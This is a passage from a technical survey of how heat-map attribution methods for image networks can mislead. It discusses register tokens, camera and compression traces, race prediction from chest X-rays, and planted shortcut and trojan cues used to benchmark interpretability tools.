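The DINO transformer had no high-norm tokens and still did much worse than the ResNet, so high norms can't be the whole explanation.

Shi and colleagues then masked patches in the photographs themselves. Removing the highest-scoring half did not reduce the transformer's accuracy, but removing the lowest-scoring 70% reduced it by up to 60%. A viewer who took the highest scores as the network's evidence would therefore have been looking at the pixels that mattered least to its accuracy.

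The masking test shows that the background pixels themselves contributed little, although Shi and colleagues describe the background patches as shortcuts. The tokens at those positions resembled the class token because they had received information about the object. When Shi and colleagues restricted attention to small windows in every layer of a small transformer, the highest-scoring patch was on the object 59.8% of the time, up from 50.1%. Accuracy dropped from 72.3% to 63.9%, so the long-range mixing that puts high scores on the background also helps the network classify images.

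### "Elsewhere" concepts

Background positions can also help to classify an object, through features that are active only where the object is not. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used a sparse dictionary, which expresses each token as a sum of a few recurring patterns, to find 32,000 concepts in DINOv2. For classes such as rabbit, fox and cat, one of the three most important concepts was active across much of the image but not on the animal.

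Fel and colleagues describe a concept that is active in the background of a photograph of an animal but disappeared when they masked the animal. They call this an "Elsewhere" concept and interpret it as "the object is present, but not here". A heat map of where the concept is active shows the background, which suggests that the classifier relies on the background, even though a map of which pixels activate the concept shows the animal.

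The evidence for the concept's importance is its average activation multiplied by its weight in a linear classifier. This measures the concept's contribution to the class score, but it doesn't show that accuracy would fall without the concept, because other concepts may carry the same information. The logical interpretation is also uncertain, because background tokens might hold a copy of the animal's identity, as Shi and colleagues' results suggest, while other concepts describe the animal's own tokens. In either case, the map of active tokens highlights the wrong pixels.

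Fel and colleagues also found hundreds of concepts active only on registers. The ones they examined responded to properties of the whole image, such as lighting, motion blur and lens effects. Since registers have no position, a map of the patch tokens leaves these concepts out.

Drexlin, Hense and Dippel (2026), in *Decoding Register Tokens Preserves Global Scene Details*, tested whether registers contain such information in a usable form. A linear model that predicted a photograph's mean colour from the average patch token explained 73.5% of the variance, and adding the registers raised this to 82.0%. They also trained a decoder to rebuild photographs from the patch tokens and registers. When they replaced the registers with those of a recoloured copy but kept the original patch tokens, the mean colour of the rebuilt photograph moved about halfway towards the copy's.

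DINOv2 also represents colour outside the registers, since the patch tokens alone predicted it fairly well. The experiment shows what a decoder can do with the registers, but a classifier may use them differently.

### Tracing scores back to the pixels

Moving information inside a network does not invalidate attribution scores for the input pixels. The gradient, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and pixel-by-pixel Shapley values all depend on how the output changes with the pixels, regardless of where the network holds the information in between. In the modified VGG-16, all four would give the bottom 54 rows a score of exactly zero, because changing those pixels cannot change the output.

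The same approach works for a concept inside the network if the concept's activation replaces the class score. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, did this for a vision transformer from the CLIP family, using a version of layer-wise relevance propagation adapted to attention. One feature, which they labelled "despair", was most active on a patch of floor, but the method attributed that activation to spilled pills elsewhere in the photograph.

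Han and colleagues checked the scores with an insertion test that started from a blank image. Patches with high pixel attribution restored a feature's activation better than the patches where the feature had been most active. Layer-wise relevance propagation did better in this test than Integrated Gradients, the plain gradient and an approximation of Shapley values.

Han and colleagues also inspected 100 features in each layer by hand. Features that were active away from their evidence were rare before layer 9 and reached about 14% at layer 22. These counts depend on subjective judgement, but they suggest that most features in this network are active near the pixels that cause them. A map of active tokens therefore often locates the evidence correctly, but readers cannot tell from the map alone when it is wrong.

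Features of the class token have no location to display. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) attributes them to features of the patch tokens, then changes the strongest contributors and reconstructs the image to see what each class-token feature represents.

Tracing the attribution back to the pixels corrects the location of the evidence. But if a register holds the photograph's mean colour, even a correct pixel map has the same problem as the map for mean brightness.

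## Camera, scanner and processing traces that models pick up

Cameras, scanners, editing software and image generators leave traces in the pixels that people usually can't see, unlike a photograph's mean colour. Many image models represent these traces, although nobody trained them to.

JPEG compression divides an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and rounds off the detail in each block, more coarsely at lower quality settings. Sharpening exaggerates the contrast at edges, and resizing blends neighbouring pixels in a way that depends on the software. These traces recur all over the image, so almost any patch gives some evidence of them, unlike mean brightness, which no single patch determines. A heat map therefore can't single out one correct location for them.

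### Reading the camera from a frozen network

Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, tested 47 visual encoders, which are networks that turn an image into a list of numbers called an embedding. Some were trained on images with class labels, some on images alone, and some, such as CLIP, on images with captions. The researchers froze each encoder and trained a linear classifier to predict from the embeddings how software had processed the image. They chose the processing at random so that the classifier could not infer it from the subject of the photograph.

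On ImageNet, caption-trained encoders reached more than 80% accuracy for JPEG compression, sharpening and resizing, where guessing would score 17%, 33% and 33%. The interpolation method used for resizing was the hardest to identify, but the best encoders still scored well above the 25% expected from guessing. Encoders trained on images alone generally had the lowest accuracy.

Nobody can change which camera took a photograph, so for camera settings the team collected 356,459 photographs from Flickr along with their Exif tags, the record of settings that a camera stores in the image file. The encoders received only the pixels. Here the subject could give the answer away, since people often photograph birds with long lenses. To prevent this, Ramos and colleagues used different photographers for training and testing, and masked the central 95% of every image, which left the encoders unable to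 recognise objects. In a picture 224 pixels wide, a square mask of that size leaves a frame about three pixels wide. (The version of the paper presented at the ICCV conference used a 90% mask, which the revised version describes as equivalent.)

From what was left, every caption-trained encoder identified the camera's manufacturer, out of nine, more than 20% of the time. Many exceeded 25% and some exceeded 30%, compared with 11% for guessing. This is too inaccurate to identify the camera behind any one photograph, but it shows that even the edge of an image contains some of the trace.

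### When matching traces change the answer

An embedding can contain information that a linear classifier finds but nothing else uses, so Ramos and colleagues tested whether the traces affect object recognition. They classified each ImageNet test image by a vote among the ten training images with the most similar embeddings. In one set-up, the training images of the correct class had the same JPEG setting as the test image, and all the others had a different one. In the opposite set-up, the images of the wrong classes had the matching setting.

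The photographs were the same in both set-ups, but accuracy differed considerably for some encoders. Caption-trained encoders were the most sensitive. JPEG compression had the largest effect, followed by sharpening and resizing, while interpolation mostly made no difference.

Both set-ups are extreme, because they need a different training set for every test image. Ramos and colleagues also tried assigning the settings at random, and giving all the training images one setting and the test image another, which is how researchers usually test robustness. In both cases, accuracy was typically only slightly lower than with one setting for all images. The usual test would therefore miss the problem, because the trace does most harm when it is correlated with the class.

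For cameras, the team took 730 pairs of photographs, called PairCams. Each pair shows the same object or scene from the same angle, once with a smartphone released in 2018 or later and once with a digital camera released in 2014 or earlier. Each encoder was given one photograph and had to find its partner among other photographs. Every encoder did worse when those other photographs came from the same type of camera as the one it was given. An encoder that was nearly perfect when they came from the other type could fall below 85% when they came from the same type.

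Phones and older cameras differ in many ways, including visible ones such as colour and sharpness. The experiment therefore shows that camera type affects retrieval, but not which trace is responsible.

### How a trace becomes a shortcut

In *Invisible Shortcuts*, a follow-up by much of the same group, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) attribute the sensitivity to correlations in the training data. Among about 40 million captioned web images that still had their Exif tags, photographs with captions about football tended to have longer focal lengths than those about plots of land, and exposure times differed between photographs of birds and kitchens. A network that has to match images to captions can therefore gain a little accuracy by detecting the camera settings.

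To test this explanation, they introduced their own correlation between JPEG settings and classes. They assigned one of 22 settings to each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so that knowing the setting would narrow the choice to about 45 classes. They then made several versions of the training set, varying the share of images recompressed with their class's setting and recompressing the rest with random settings. They trained a ResNet-50 on each version.

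As the planted correlation between compression setting and class grew stronger, the networks recognised objects better in test images with the same correlation and worse in the original test images. They had learned to use the compression setting as a shortcut. Their embeddings also revealed more about resizing, camera make and aperture, although Stojnić and colleagues had not linked any of these to the classes.

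After the second of five blocks of layers, a linear classifier could already identify the JPEG setting well, whichever images the network had been trained on. After the third block, the setting became harder to identify in the network trained on ordinary ImageNet but easier in the one trained with a strong planted correlation. Ordinary training thus seems to make the network discard part of the trace once it stops being useful.

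Stojnić and colleagues also trained networks on three sets of 6.4 million captioned images, in which the link between topic and camera settings was weaker than usual, natural or stronger. The stronger link consistently made retrieval more sensitive to camera type, but the accuracy of linear classifiers at predicting the settings followed no such clear pattern. How easily a trace can be read from a network is therefore a poor guide to how much the trace interferes with the network's task.

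Much of this sensitivity can be removed. Stojnić and colleagues added one linear layer to pretrained encoders and trained it to hide JPEG settings. The encoders also became less sensitive to other traces. They recognised objects as well as before or slightly better, so they evidently didn't need the traces for ordinary object recognition.

The same kind of correlation could connect a lens with a country. Suppose that half of a model's training photographs come from country A and half from country B, and that a certain old camera took 60% of the photographs from A but only 20% of those from B. Its lens blurs the corners in 90% of its photographs, while other cameras do so in 10% of theirs. Then

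P(blur | A) = 0.6 · 0.9 + 0.4 · 0.1 = 0.58

P(blur | B) = 0.2 · 0.9 + 0.8 · 0.1 = 0.26

A photograph with blurred corners comes from A with probability 0.58 / (0.58 + 0.26), or 69%. A model trained to predict the country could learn to use the blur without any information about cameras. If a tourist took the old camera to B, the model would be more likely to place the photographs in A.

This chain is hypothetical, and no known geolocation study has demonstrated it. The results on camera traces make the first step plausible, but the step from camera to country is an assumption. *Object-Level Explanations for Image Geolocation Models* (2026) observes that geolocation research has generally concentrated on accuracy rather than on the cues behind it. Its method cuts a photograph into object-like regions and ranks them by their overlap with a heat map, so it could pick out a road sign but could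 not identify lens blur as the cue.

### Race in chest X-rays

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images, a task radiologists generally consider impossible. The AUROC for identifying Black patients from chest X-rays was between 0.94 and 0.99, where guessing would score 0.5. It was at least 0.96 when a network trained on one collection was tested on another.

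The study treats race as a social category, so the question is what in the images correlates with it. Body mass index alone gave an AUROC of 0.55. A model that combined age, sex, disease and body build reached only 0.65. Gichoya and colleagues then altered the X-rays to find out where the information was:

| Change to the X-ray | Race prediction |
|---|---|
| Remove any one cell of a 3 × 3 grid | hardly affected |
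| Keep only one cell of the grid | in most cases almost as good as with the whole image |
| Cover the regions that heat maps highlighted | worse, but AUROC still at least 0.67 |
| Keep only fine detail | still good when radiologists could not tell that it was an X-ray |
| Keep only coarse structure | good until the image was badly degraded |
| Reduce to 4 × 4 pixels | still better than chance |

Removing one cell changes very little because another can replace it, as with the maximum of two pixels. An occlusion map made with squares of that size would therefore be nearly empty. Covering the highlighted regions did reduce performance, so the heat maps may have marked some useful evidence, but covering large parts of an image can itself disrupt a network. Gichoya and colleagues called their heat-map analysis "non-contributory" because no region consistently informed the predictions.

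Some of the information may not depend on position at all. Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, found that a count of the pixels at each grey level is enough to predict race, according to the summary in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026). Shuffling the pixels of an X-ray would leave these counts unchanged, so no arrangement of highlighted regions could explain such a prediction.

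Gichoya and colleagues doubted that differences in how hospitals take X-rays explained why networks could predict race, because networks trained on data from a single hospital or a single type of equipment also predicted it well. According to Sutariya and Petersen, however, William Lotter found in 2024 that technical settings, including the view, contribute substantially. The X-rays pass through the chest either from back to front, usually with the patient standing, or from front to back, often because the patient is too ill to stand. Yayan (2026), in *Projection-Related Bias in the Detection of Thoracic Abnormalities*, also stresses that the view is closely associated with the patient's condition. A single hospital takes both views, so tests within one hospital don't rule out the view as a cue.

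*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Lotter also reduced a racial gap in missed diagnoses by choosing a separate decision threshold for each view. This makes the view part of the explanation, but it does not account for everything Gichoya and colleagues found.

Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RadDiff*, looked for other cues with a system that describes in words how two sets of X-rays differ. They trained a network to predict race, then compared the X-rays it confidently classified as those of White patients with those it confidently classified as those of Asian patients. Many of the differences concerned medical procedures, such as where the tip of a catheter or breathing tube lay. They conclude that non-biological factors largely drive race prediction, but their evidence does not establish this, because the network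 may not have used the differences the system found. The system is also unlikely to describe a faint pattern that no radiologist would mention, because it is built on radiology reports.

The answer may vary by image type. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that networks given ultrasound videos of the heart predicted age and sex accurately across institutions. They predicted race less well, and their race predictions seemed to rely on known confounders.

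Equipment can also become a shortcut for a diagnosis. If a hospital sends emergency patients to one scanner and routine patients to another, a network can use the scanner's trace to predict a broken hip without finding the fracture. Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) studied this kind of confounding in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, which includes scanner type among the healthcare variables. The review *AI pitfalls and what not to do* describes similar cases in which networks meant to detect pneumonia or COVID-19 had learned which institution an image came from.

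### Encoded information and used information

Suppose a network represents each photograph by two numbers, s for the shape of the object and t for the camera trace, and computes its output as

f = s + w·t

A linear classifier can read t from this representation perfectly, whatever the value of w. If w is zero, the network encodes the trace but does not use it. If w is 0.5, changing t from −1 to 1 raises the output by 1 even though the object is the same. Telling the two cases apart requires changing or removing the trace and observing the output.

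Gichoya and colleagues trained networks to predict race from X-rays and succeeded, showing that the images contain information about race. A network trained for diagnosis may keep much less of that information. Sutariya and Petersen trained such a network, froze it, and trained a classifier to predict race from its representation. The classifier's AUROC was only 0.64, and 0.62 on X-rays from another hospital. Cropping the X-rays to the lungs lowered the 0.62 to 0.59 with hardly any loss of diagnostic accuracy, but did not lower the 0.64.

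Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, measured encoding and use in the same six frozen networks, with 230,697 X-rays. For each patient characteristic a, they predicted the embedding z from a with a linear model and subtracted the prediction:

z̃ = z − ẑ(a)

They then trained a new diagnostic classifier on what remained and compared it with the original. These are the averages over ten findings, such as fluid around the lungs:

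| Characteristic | AUROC for reading it from the embedding | Fall in diagnostic AUROC after removing it |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

Heart failure was the hardest of the three to read but mattered most to the diagnosis. Its importance makes medical sense because heart failure often causes an enlarged heart and fluid in the lungs, which are among the findings. Across 24 characteristics, the strength of each one's statistical association with a finding explained about half of the variation in the fall. How easily a characteristic could be read explained very little more.

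The small fall for race shows that these diagnoses hardly need the linear part of the race signal, but the original classifiers may still have used race. Subtracting a linear prediction removes only part of the information, and a small neural network could still recover race from the remainder with an AUROC of 0.91. Kim and colleagues also retrained the diagnostic classifier after each removal, so it could make up for the loss with correlated information. When they tried a non-linear form of removal on five characteristics, the ranking was the same, with sex and race at the bottom.

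Unequal errors between groups do not prove that a model uses group membership either. Lotfinia and colleagues tested 117 chest X-ray models, each a simple classifier on a frozen encoder, at two hospitals. The AUROC did not differ significantly between race groups within either hospital. But with the same decision threshold for everyone, the false alarm rate differed significantly in 107 of the models at one hospital and 54 at the other. The median gaps were 12 and 6 extra false alarms per 100 X-rays without the finding. The same pattern appeared with a randomly weighted encoder, so such a gap can arise even when the encoder has learned nothing about race.

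The evidence that models use these patterns is much stronger for JPEG compression than for race in X-rays. Ramos and colleagues could recompress a photograph without altering its subject and see the classification change. Nobody can yet run the same test for race in an X-ray, because nobody has isolated the pattern that would have to change.

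## Whether heat maps reveal planted cues that people cannot see

Researchers can test heat maps against a known answer by altering the training images so that a cue predicts the label. They confirm that the trained network depends on the cue, then check whether a heat map shows it. Between 2021 and 2023, three groups ran such tests with cues that ranged from a smiling emoji to a slight change of colour.

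Confirming that a network depends on a planted cue is hard. In one earlier benchmark, the background of each photograph perfectly predicted whether the animal was a dog or a bird, and heat maps were supposed to highlight only the background. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, found that a network trained on those images could reach high accuracy from the background alone, from the animal alone or from both. The benchmark would therefore have counted a map that highlighted the dog as wrong even if the network was using the dog.

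### Making the planted cue the only useful one

Zhou and colleagues solved this problem by corrupting the labels. They kept each image's label with probability r and flipped it otherwise, and only then added a cue that matched the new label. A network that ignores the cue has an expected accuracy of at most

max(r, 1 − r)

When r = 0.5, each label is a coin toss, so nothing in the original photograph predicts it. A network that still labels 95% of 200 test images correctly must be using the cue, since the probability of doing so by chance is below 10⁻⁴³.

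The photographs showed birds, 1,200 of each species, and the network was a ResNet-34, a smaller relative of ResNet-50. It had to tell apart two species that are easily confused, such as two kinds of tern. Zhou and colleagues used five cues, chosen to resemble accidents of data collection:

| Cue | Altered region | Change | Strengths in the visibility test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | everything outside a central circle | Gaussian blur | 2 to 10 pixels |
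| Brightness | a central circle | dimming, strongest in the middle | 0.1 to 0.3 of the full range |
| Hue | a vertical stripe | colours shift one way, then the other | 0.05 to 0.25 of the full range |
| Noise | a vertical stripe | random pixels get random colours | 2% to 10% of pixels |
| Watermark | a rectangle | "IMG" and four digits, somewhere inside it | letters 7 to 15 pixels high |

Only one of the two classes received the cue. Because a network can also recognise the other class by the cue's absence, the answer key was the whole region where the cue could appear, in images of both classes. The measure was the share of attribution inside that region:

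share = Σ |aᵢ| over the region / Σ |aᵢ| over the whole image

Zhou and colleagues argue that if the network uses only the cue, the share of attribution inside the cue's region should be close to 100%, whatever the region's size. For a random map, that share would equal the fraction of the image the region covers.

### Results by type of cue

Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks, each with a randomly chosen pair of species and type of cue, and examined the 70% that exceeded 95% accuracy. They compared the plain gradient, SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient over 50 noisy copies of the image), Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP. None of the five consistently placed close to 100% of its attribution on the pixels that the cue had altered. SHAP did best, placing an average of 69% there when the altered region covered an average of 40% of the image. That is about halfway between a random map and a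 perfect one, and means that an altered pixel received roughly 3.3 times as much attribution as an unaltered one.

The methods tracked the watermark better than the other cues. As a network's accuracy rose during training, it had to depend more on the cue, so the share should have risen too. It rose most consistently for SHAP on watermarks. With other methods and cues, the trend was very mild or very noisy.

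A second test varied r from 0.5 to 1, so that the birds themselves gradually became useful again. To predict how the share should change, Zhou and colleagues used Shapley values for accuracy. Suppose a network is always right. If the cue becomes available first, it raises accuracy from 0.5 to 1. If it comes second, after the bird, it adds at least 1 − r, since the bird alone gives an accuracy of at most r. The average of the two, divided by the total gain of 0.5, is the cue's share:

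share ≥ 1.5 − r

At r = 0.8, the cue should therefore get at least 70% of the attribution. SHAP's share for the watermark fell clearly as r rose, and the gradient's share stayed in the predicted range for watermarked images but not for the others. For blur, brightness, hue and noise, the maps hardly changed with r.

The visibility test kept the region fixed and made the cue fainter or stronger. If the network relies on a cue, how visible it is to people should not affect the map. But SHAP generally gave stronger cues more attribution. LIME and Grad-CAM stayed roughly constant, while the gradient's results for images with and without the cue diverged. SHAP, the best method overall, was therefore weaker on the cues people are more likely to miss.

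The 100% target is too strict for some of these cues. Suppose a photograph has a brightness of 0.5 throughout and the cue dims the centre to 0.3. A network can't recognise the dimming from the centre alone, because some photographs are dark there anyway, so it might use the surroundings as a suppressor, subtracting the centre from them to output 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. With a black baseline, the surroundings score +0.5 and the centre −0.3. Only 0.3/0.8, or 37.5%, of the absolute attribution falls inside the altered region, yet the map is correct for this function. The target is fairer for watermarks, because a network can recognise lettering without such a comparison. Some of the shortfall on brightness and hue may therefore come from the target rather than the methods.

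### A hospital tag, a stripe and a blurred background

Zhou and colleagues knew where to look for the cue, but a person checking a network before a hospital uses it usually doesn't. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) designed their tests to reflect that situation in *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They used hand X-rays, which doctors use to estimate a child's bone age, X-rays of knees with arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. They altered the training images of one class by adding a hospital tag reading "MGH", adding vertical stripes, or blurring the background.

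They confirmed each network's dependence with a spurious score. For a cue linked to class j, it is

P( the network chooses j after the cue is added | it did not choose j before )

A network counted as faulty if its score exceeded 0.85 for one of the cues, and as normal if its score was below 0.1 for all three cues and every class. This test compares the network's outputs for the same images with and without the cue, so it doesn't require a heat map, but it works only for someone who already suspects the cue.

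The heat maps came from the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop, a version of the gradient that lets only positive values pass backwards through each ReLU. Adebayo and colleagues compared maps by structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. They read 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and more than 0.75 as high. Three comparisons mattered:

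- Detection compares a faulty network's map of an image containing the cue with an ideal map that highlights only the cue. High is good.
- The false-alarm measure compares the maps that a normal and a faulty network give for the same image with the cue. High is bad, because the normal network then looks faulty too.
- The cause-for-concern measure compares the two networks' maps for an image without the cue. High is bad, because nothing in the map would alert a person who had no images with the cue.

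These are the values for the hand X-rays:

| Cue and measure | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag: detection | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag: false alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Tag: cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Blur: detection | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Blur: false alarm | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Blur: cause for concern | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |

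Detection was much worse for the blur than for the tag in all three collections. On the knees, it ranged from 0.47 to 0.76 for the tag and from 0.13 to 0.31 for the blur. On the dogs, it ranged from 0.71 to 0.88 for the tag and from 0.29 to 0.35 for the blur. Results for the stripes were similar to those for the tag.

Part of this gap probably comes from the size of the cues. Structural similarity compares two pictures window by window, and two windows that are both black match perfectly. The ideal map for a small tag is almost entirely black, so a faint map resembles most of it. The ideal map for a blurred background is bright over a large area, so a faint map resembles hardly any of it. The appendix also has a table of blur results for the hand X-rays under a different label, SISM-GT, with values from 0.49 to 0.92. If this table makes the same comparison as the main table, as its label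 suggests, the two conflict. The blur result is therefore less certain than it looks in the main table, although Adebayo and colleagues conclude that every method struggled with the blur.

The false alarms are more damaging because the cue and its size stay the same and only the network changes. Adebayo and colleagues also compared normal networks' maps of tagged images with the ideal map, which highlights only the tag. On the dog photographs, the similarity was 0.73 to 0.81, almost as high as for the faulty networks. With the plain gradient, it was higher for the normal network (0.76) than for the faulty one (0.71). A viewer who saw the tag highlighted could not have told which network relied on it. Clark and colleagues found the same with their watermark four years later.

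The cause-for-concern values are harder to interpret. For every method except Guided Backprop, they lie between 0.22 and 0.42 across the three collections, which is weak similarity on the paper's scale, so the faulty and normal networks produced different maps of ordinary images. But two normal networks trained separately would also produce somewhat different maps, and we would need to know how large that difference is to interpret the values. Someone checking a single network also has no normal version to compare it with.

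### Explanations other than heat maps

Adebayo and colleagues ran the same tests on TCAV, which measures how strongly a class score responds to a concept that the user defines with example images. For the hand X-rays, the ordinary concepts were six regions that a radiologist would inspect, such as the wrist and particular finger joints. When the user also supplied the tag or the stripes as a concept, TCAV showed that the faulty network relied on it. TCAV did not show reliance on the blur, even when the user supplied blur as a concept.

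When the cue was not among the concepts tested with TCAV, a statistical test found no difference between faulty and normal networks in their scores for anatomical concepts. A network that had learned to use the hospital tag still appeared to be using finger joints. TCAV did produce fewer false alarms than the heat maps.

ACE finds concepts automatically by cutting images into segments and grouping similar ones, so it can only find a cue that the cutting isolates. When Adebayo and colleagues ran its segmentation algorithms, the algorithms isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and were ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

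Another kind of explanation shows training images instead of a map. Influence functions rank training images by the estimated change in the error on a test image if each training image counted for more. For test images that contained the cue, more of the top-ranked training images also contained it when the network was faulty. This was true of the blur as well as the visible cues. The user would still have to choose a blurred test image and then notice that the training images were blurred too. The ranking could even reassure a user who didn't suspect blur, because more of the top-ranked images also belonged to the right class.

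### Two hundred people judge the networks

Similarity scores can't settle whether people would notice a problem, so Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 participants to judge a dog-breed classifier. Their experience varied widely: 51 were machine-learning researchers or practitioners, and 52 had no familiarity with the field. Each rated how likely they were to recommend the network for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). A random half of the design warned participants explicitly about possible spurious cues, and the other half did not. The control condition showed only the network's predictions. These are the median ratings:

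| Explanation | Normal network, no warning | Normal network, warning | Faulty network, no warning | Faulty network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None (control) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only the TCAV group reliably rejected the faulty network, and only when warned. Adebayo and colleagues limit that success to visible cues. SmoothGrad maps still helped somewhat, since people who saw them gave the faulty network a median rating of 3 and the normal one a median of 4, with or without the warning. People without an explanation never rated the faulty network lower than the normal one. A rating of 3, the middle of the scale, suggests doubt but would not keep a faulty network out of a hospital.

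When a suspected cue is visible, Adebayo and colleagues recommend making heat maps of images that contain it, for the class it predicts. To do this, the user must already have a good idea of what the cue is and which class it predicts.

### Visible triggers and the blank map

A heat map can fail to reveal even an obvious cue confined to a small area. In *Benchmarking Interpretability Tools for Deep Neural Networks*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted trojans in a ResNet-50. A trojan is a hidden behaviour in which a trigger makes a network give an output that somebody chose in advance. One trigger was a smiling emoji that made the network label any photograph "bullfrog". Another was a green star that made it label a wallet "orangutan". The patches measured 64 by 64 pixels in images of 224 by 224, and they appeared in only one of every 3,000 training images. Each trigger worked on at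 least 85% of the images it was meant for, while overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points.

They then ran 16 attribution methods on 100 images that contained a patch. The ideal map was 1 on the patch and 0 elsewhere, and the score was the average absolute difference between the ideal map and the method's map. Most methods usually beat a simple edge detector, but most almost always did worse than a blank map. Only occlusion, the grey-square method from 2013, frequently beat the blank map.

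Casper and colleagues warn that a map can be informative without highlighting the whole patch and nothing else. They also point out that a blank map is easy to beat in principle, since a map with one highlighted pixel on the patch would do it. A short calculation shows how demanding the test is for a map with scores everywhere. Let q be the patch's share of the image, a the average score on the patch (between 0 and 1), and s the average absolute score elsewhere. The errors are

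heat map: q(1 − a) + (1 − q)s  blank map: q

The heat map scores better than a blank map only if qa is greater than (1 − q)s, meaning that more than half of the total attribution falls on the patch. Because the patch covers 8.2% of the image, the average attribution of its pixels must be more than 11.25 times that of the rest. A map in which the emoji was ten times as bright as its surroundings would score worse than a blank map, though any viewer would see the emoji at once. A map with SHAP's average concentration in the bird experiment, 3.3 to 1, would also score worse.

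In a later version of the paper, Casper and colleagues replaced the distance with the correlation between each map and the ideal one, which doesn't penalise faint scores, and added a second network, VGG19. Occlusion was again the only method that consistently beat the edge detector. The plain gradient, LIME and sampled Shapley values were modestly better than the edge detector on average. So the blank-map result exaggerates the failure, but the methods' weak performance doesn't depend on using the distance measure. Occlusion may have had an advantage, since a compact, medium-sized patch is the kind of cue it finds most easily. Casper and colleagues note that it has trouble with very small features, very large ones and sets of features.

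### Newer audits of shortcuts

Since 2025, researchers have mostly tried to learn more from heat maps by combining many of them. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) presents Segment Attribution Tables, which list the average attribution of each meaningful segment of an image, such as "sky" or "wheel". In artificial data made from ImageNet and in photographs of human actions, the tables revealed shortcuts that changed position from image to image, even when only a few images contained them. People therefore don't need to notice a rare cue by eye, but the cue must still coincide with a segment.

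*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) combines heat maps with the idea behind influence functions to show which pixels are involved when a training image affects a test result. Its experiment added a patch to training images in CIFAR-10, a collection of very small photographs, and to test images of ships. As the patch became more common in training, the network increasingly mistook the ships for dogs, and more of the top 10% of pixels in the maps lay on the patch. The maps therefore tracked how much the network relied on the cue, which the older methods did mainly for watermarks. But like a watermark, this cue was visible and confined to one place.

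Achara, Puvol-Antón and Hammers (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, object that most heat-map audits assume people can see the shortcut. They give the example of networks that predict a patient's sex from chest X-rays or brain scans using cues people cannot see. They correlate attribution profiles, rather than inspecting maps by eye, to find candidate regions linked to the sensitive attribute. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) groups attribution maps to find several unknown shortcuts at once, then masks the suspected evidence or suppresses it inside the network, in both convolutional networks and transformers.

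Statistical analysis can find a region that no viewer would have picked out, but it still identifies only a region. If the cue is a blurred background, even a perfect result would only highlight the background, and a viewer would probably conclude that the network recognised grass or a hospital bed rather than the blur. The direct comparisons of visible and less visible cues are still those from 2021 and 2022, which used convolutional networks and are weak evidence about today's vision transformers.

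### Planted cues without a boundary

Zhou and colleagues required every cue to alter only part of the image, and Adebayo and colleagues describe all three of theirs as "spatially localized". Both needed cues with a boundary so that they could check the heat maps against a known region. If a cue altered every pixel, that region would be the whole image, and every map, even a random one, would have 100% of its attribution inside it. Their experiments are therefore a much better test of whether a cue's visibility matters than of whether its location does. The blurred backgrounds come closest to a whole-image property because they cover a large area, but they still have an edge.

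These experiments only partly tested whether heat maps reveal cues that people cannot see. A blurred background or a stripe of shifted colour is easy to overlook, but most people could see it once somebody pointed it out. None of the cues was as faint as the trace a camera's sensor leaves in an image.

There is less evidence about cues that fill the whole image. Clark and colleagues' lightness experiment needed no boundary because it compared colour channels instead of regions. Casper and colleagues planted four triggers that changed the style of an entire photograph to the texture and colours of jaguar fur, elephant skin, jellybeans or wood grain, but they tested heat maps only on their patch triggers.

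They did test the style triggers with nine tools that generate or select images to show what sets off a given output. In surveys, 1,000 people looked at these images and chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would have been right 12.5% of the time. With the best single tools, people chose correctly slightly less than half the time across all kinds of trigger, and no tool was generally successful with the style triggers. These tools don't score the pixels of a given image, so heat maps are not the only method that has difficulty with cues that fill the image.

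## Attributing to frequencies, scales and other patterns instead of pixels

If a network measures the strength of one wave running across the whole image, a pixel map splits the result into thousands of small scores, although one number would describe it. An image can also be written as a weighted sum of patterns, such as waves, and the methods that score pixels can score the weights of those patterns instead.

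### An extra layer in front of the network

A basis is a set of patterns b₁, …, bₙ whose weighted sum reproduces any image:

x = z₁b₁ + … + zₙbₙ = T⁻¹z

A transform T computes the weights z, called the image's coefficients, from the pixels x (z = Tx), and the inverse transform T⁻¹ turns them back into the image. In the Fourier transform, the patterns are waves of different frequencies and directions.

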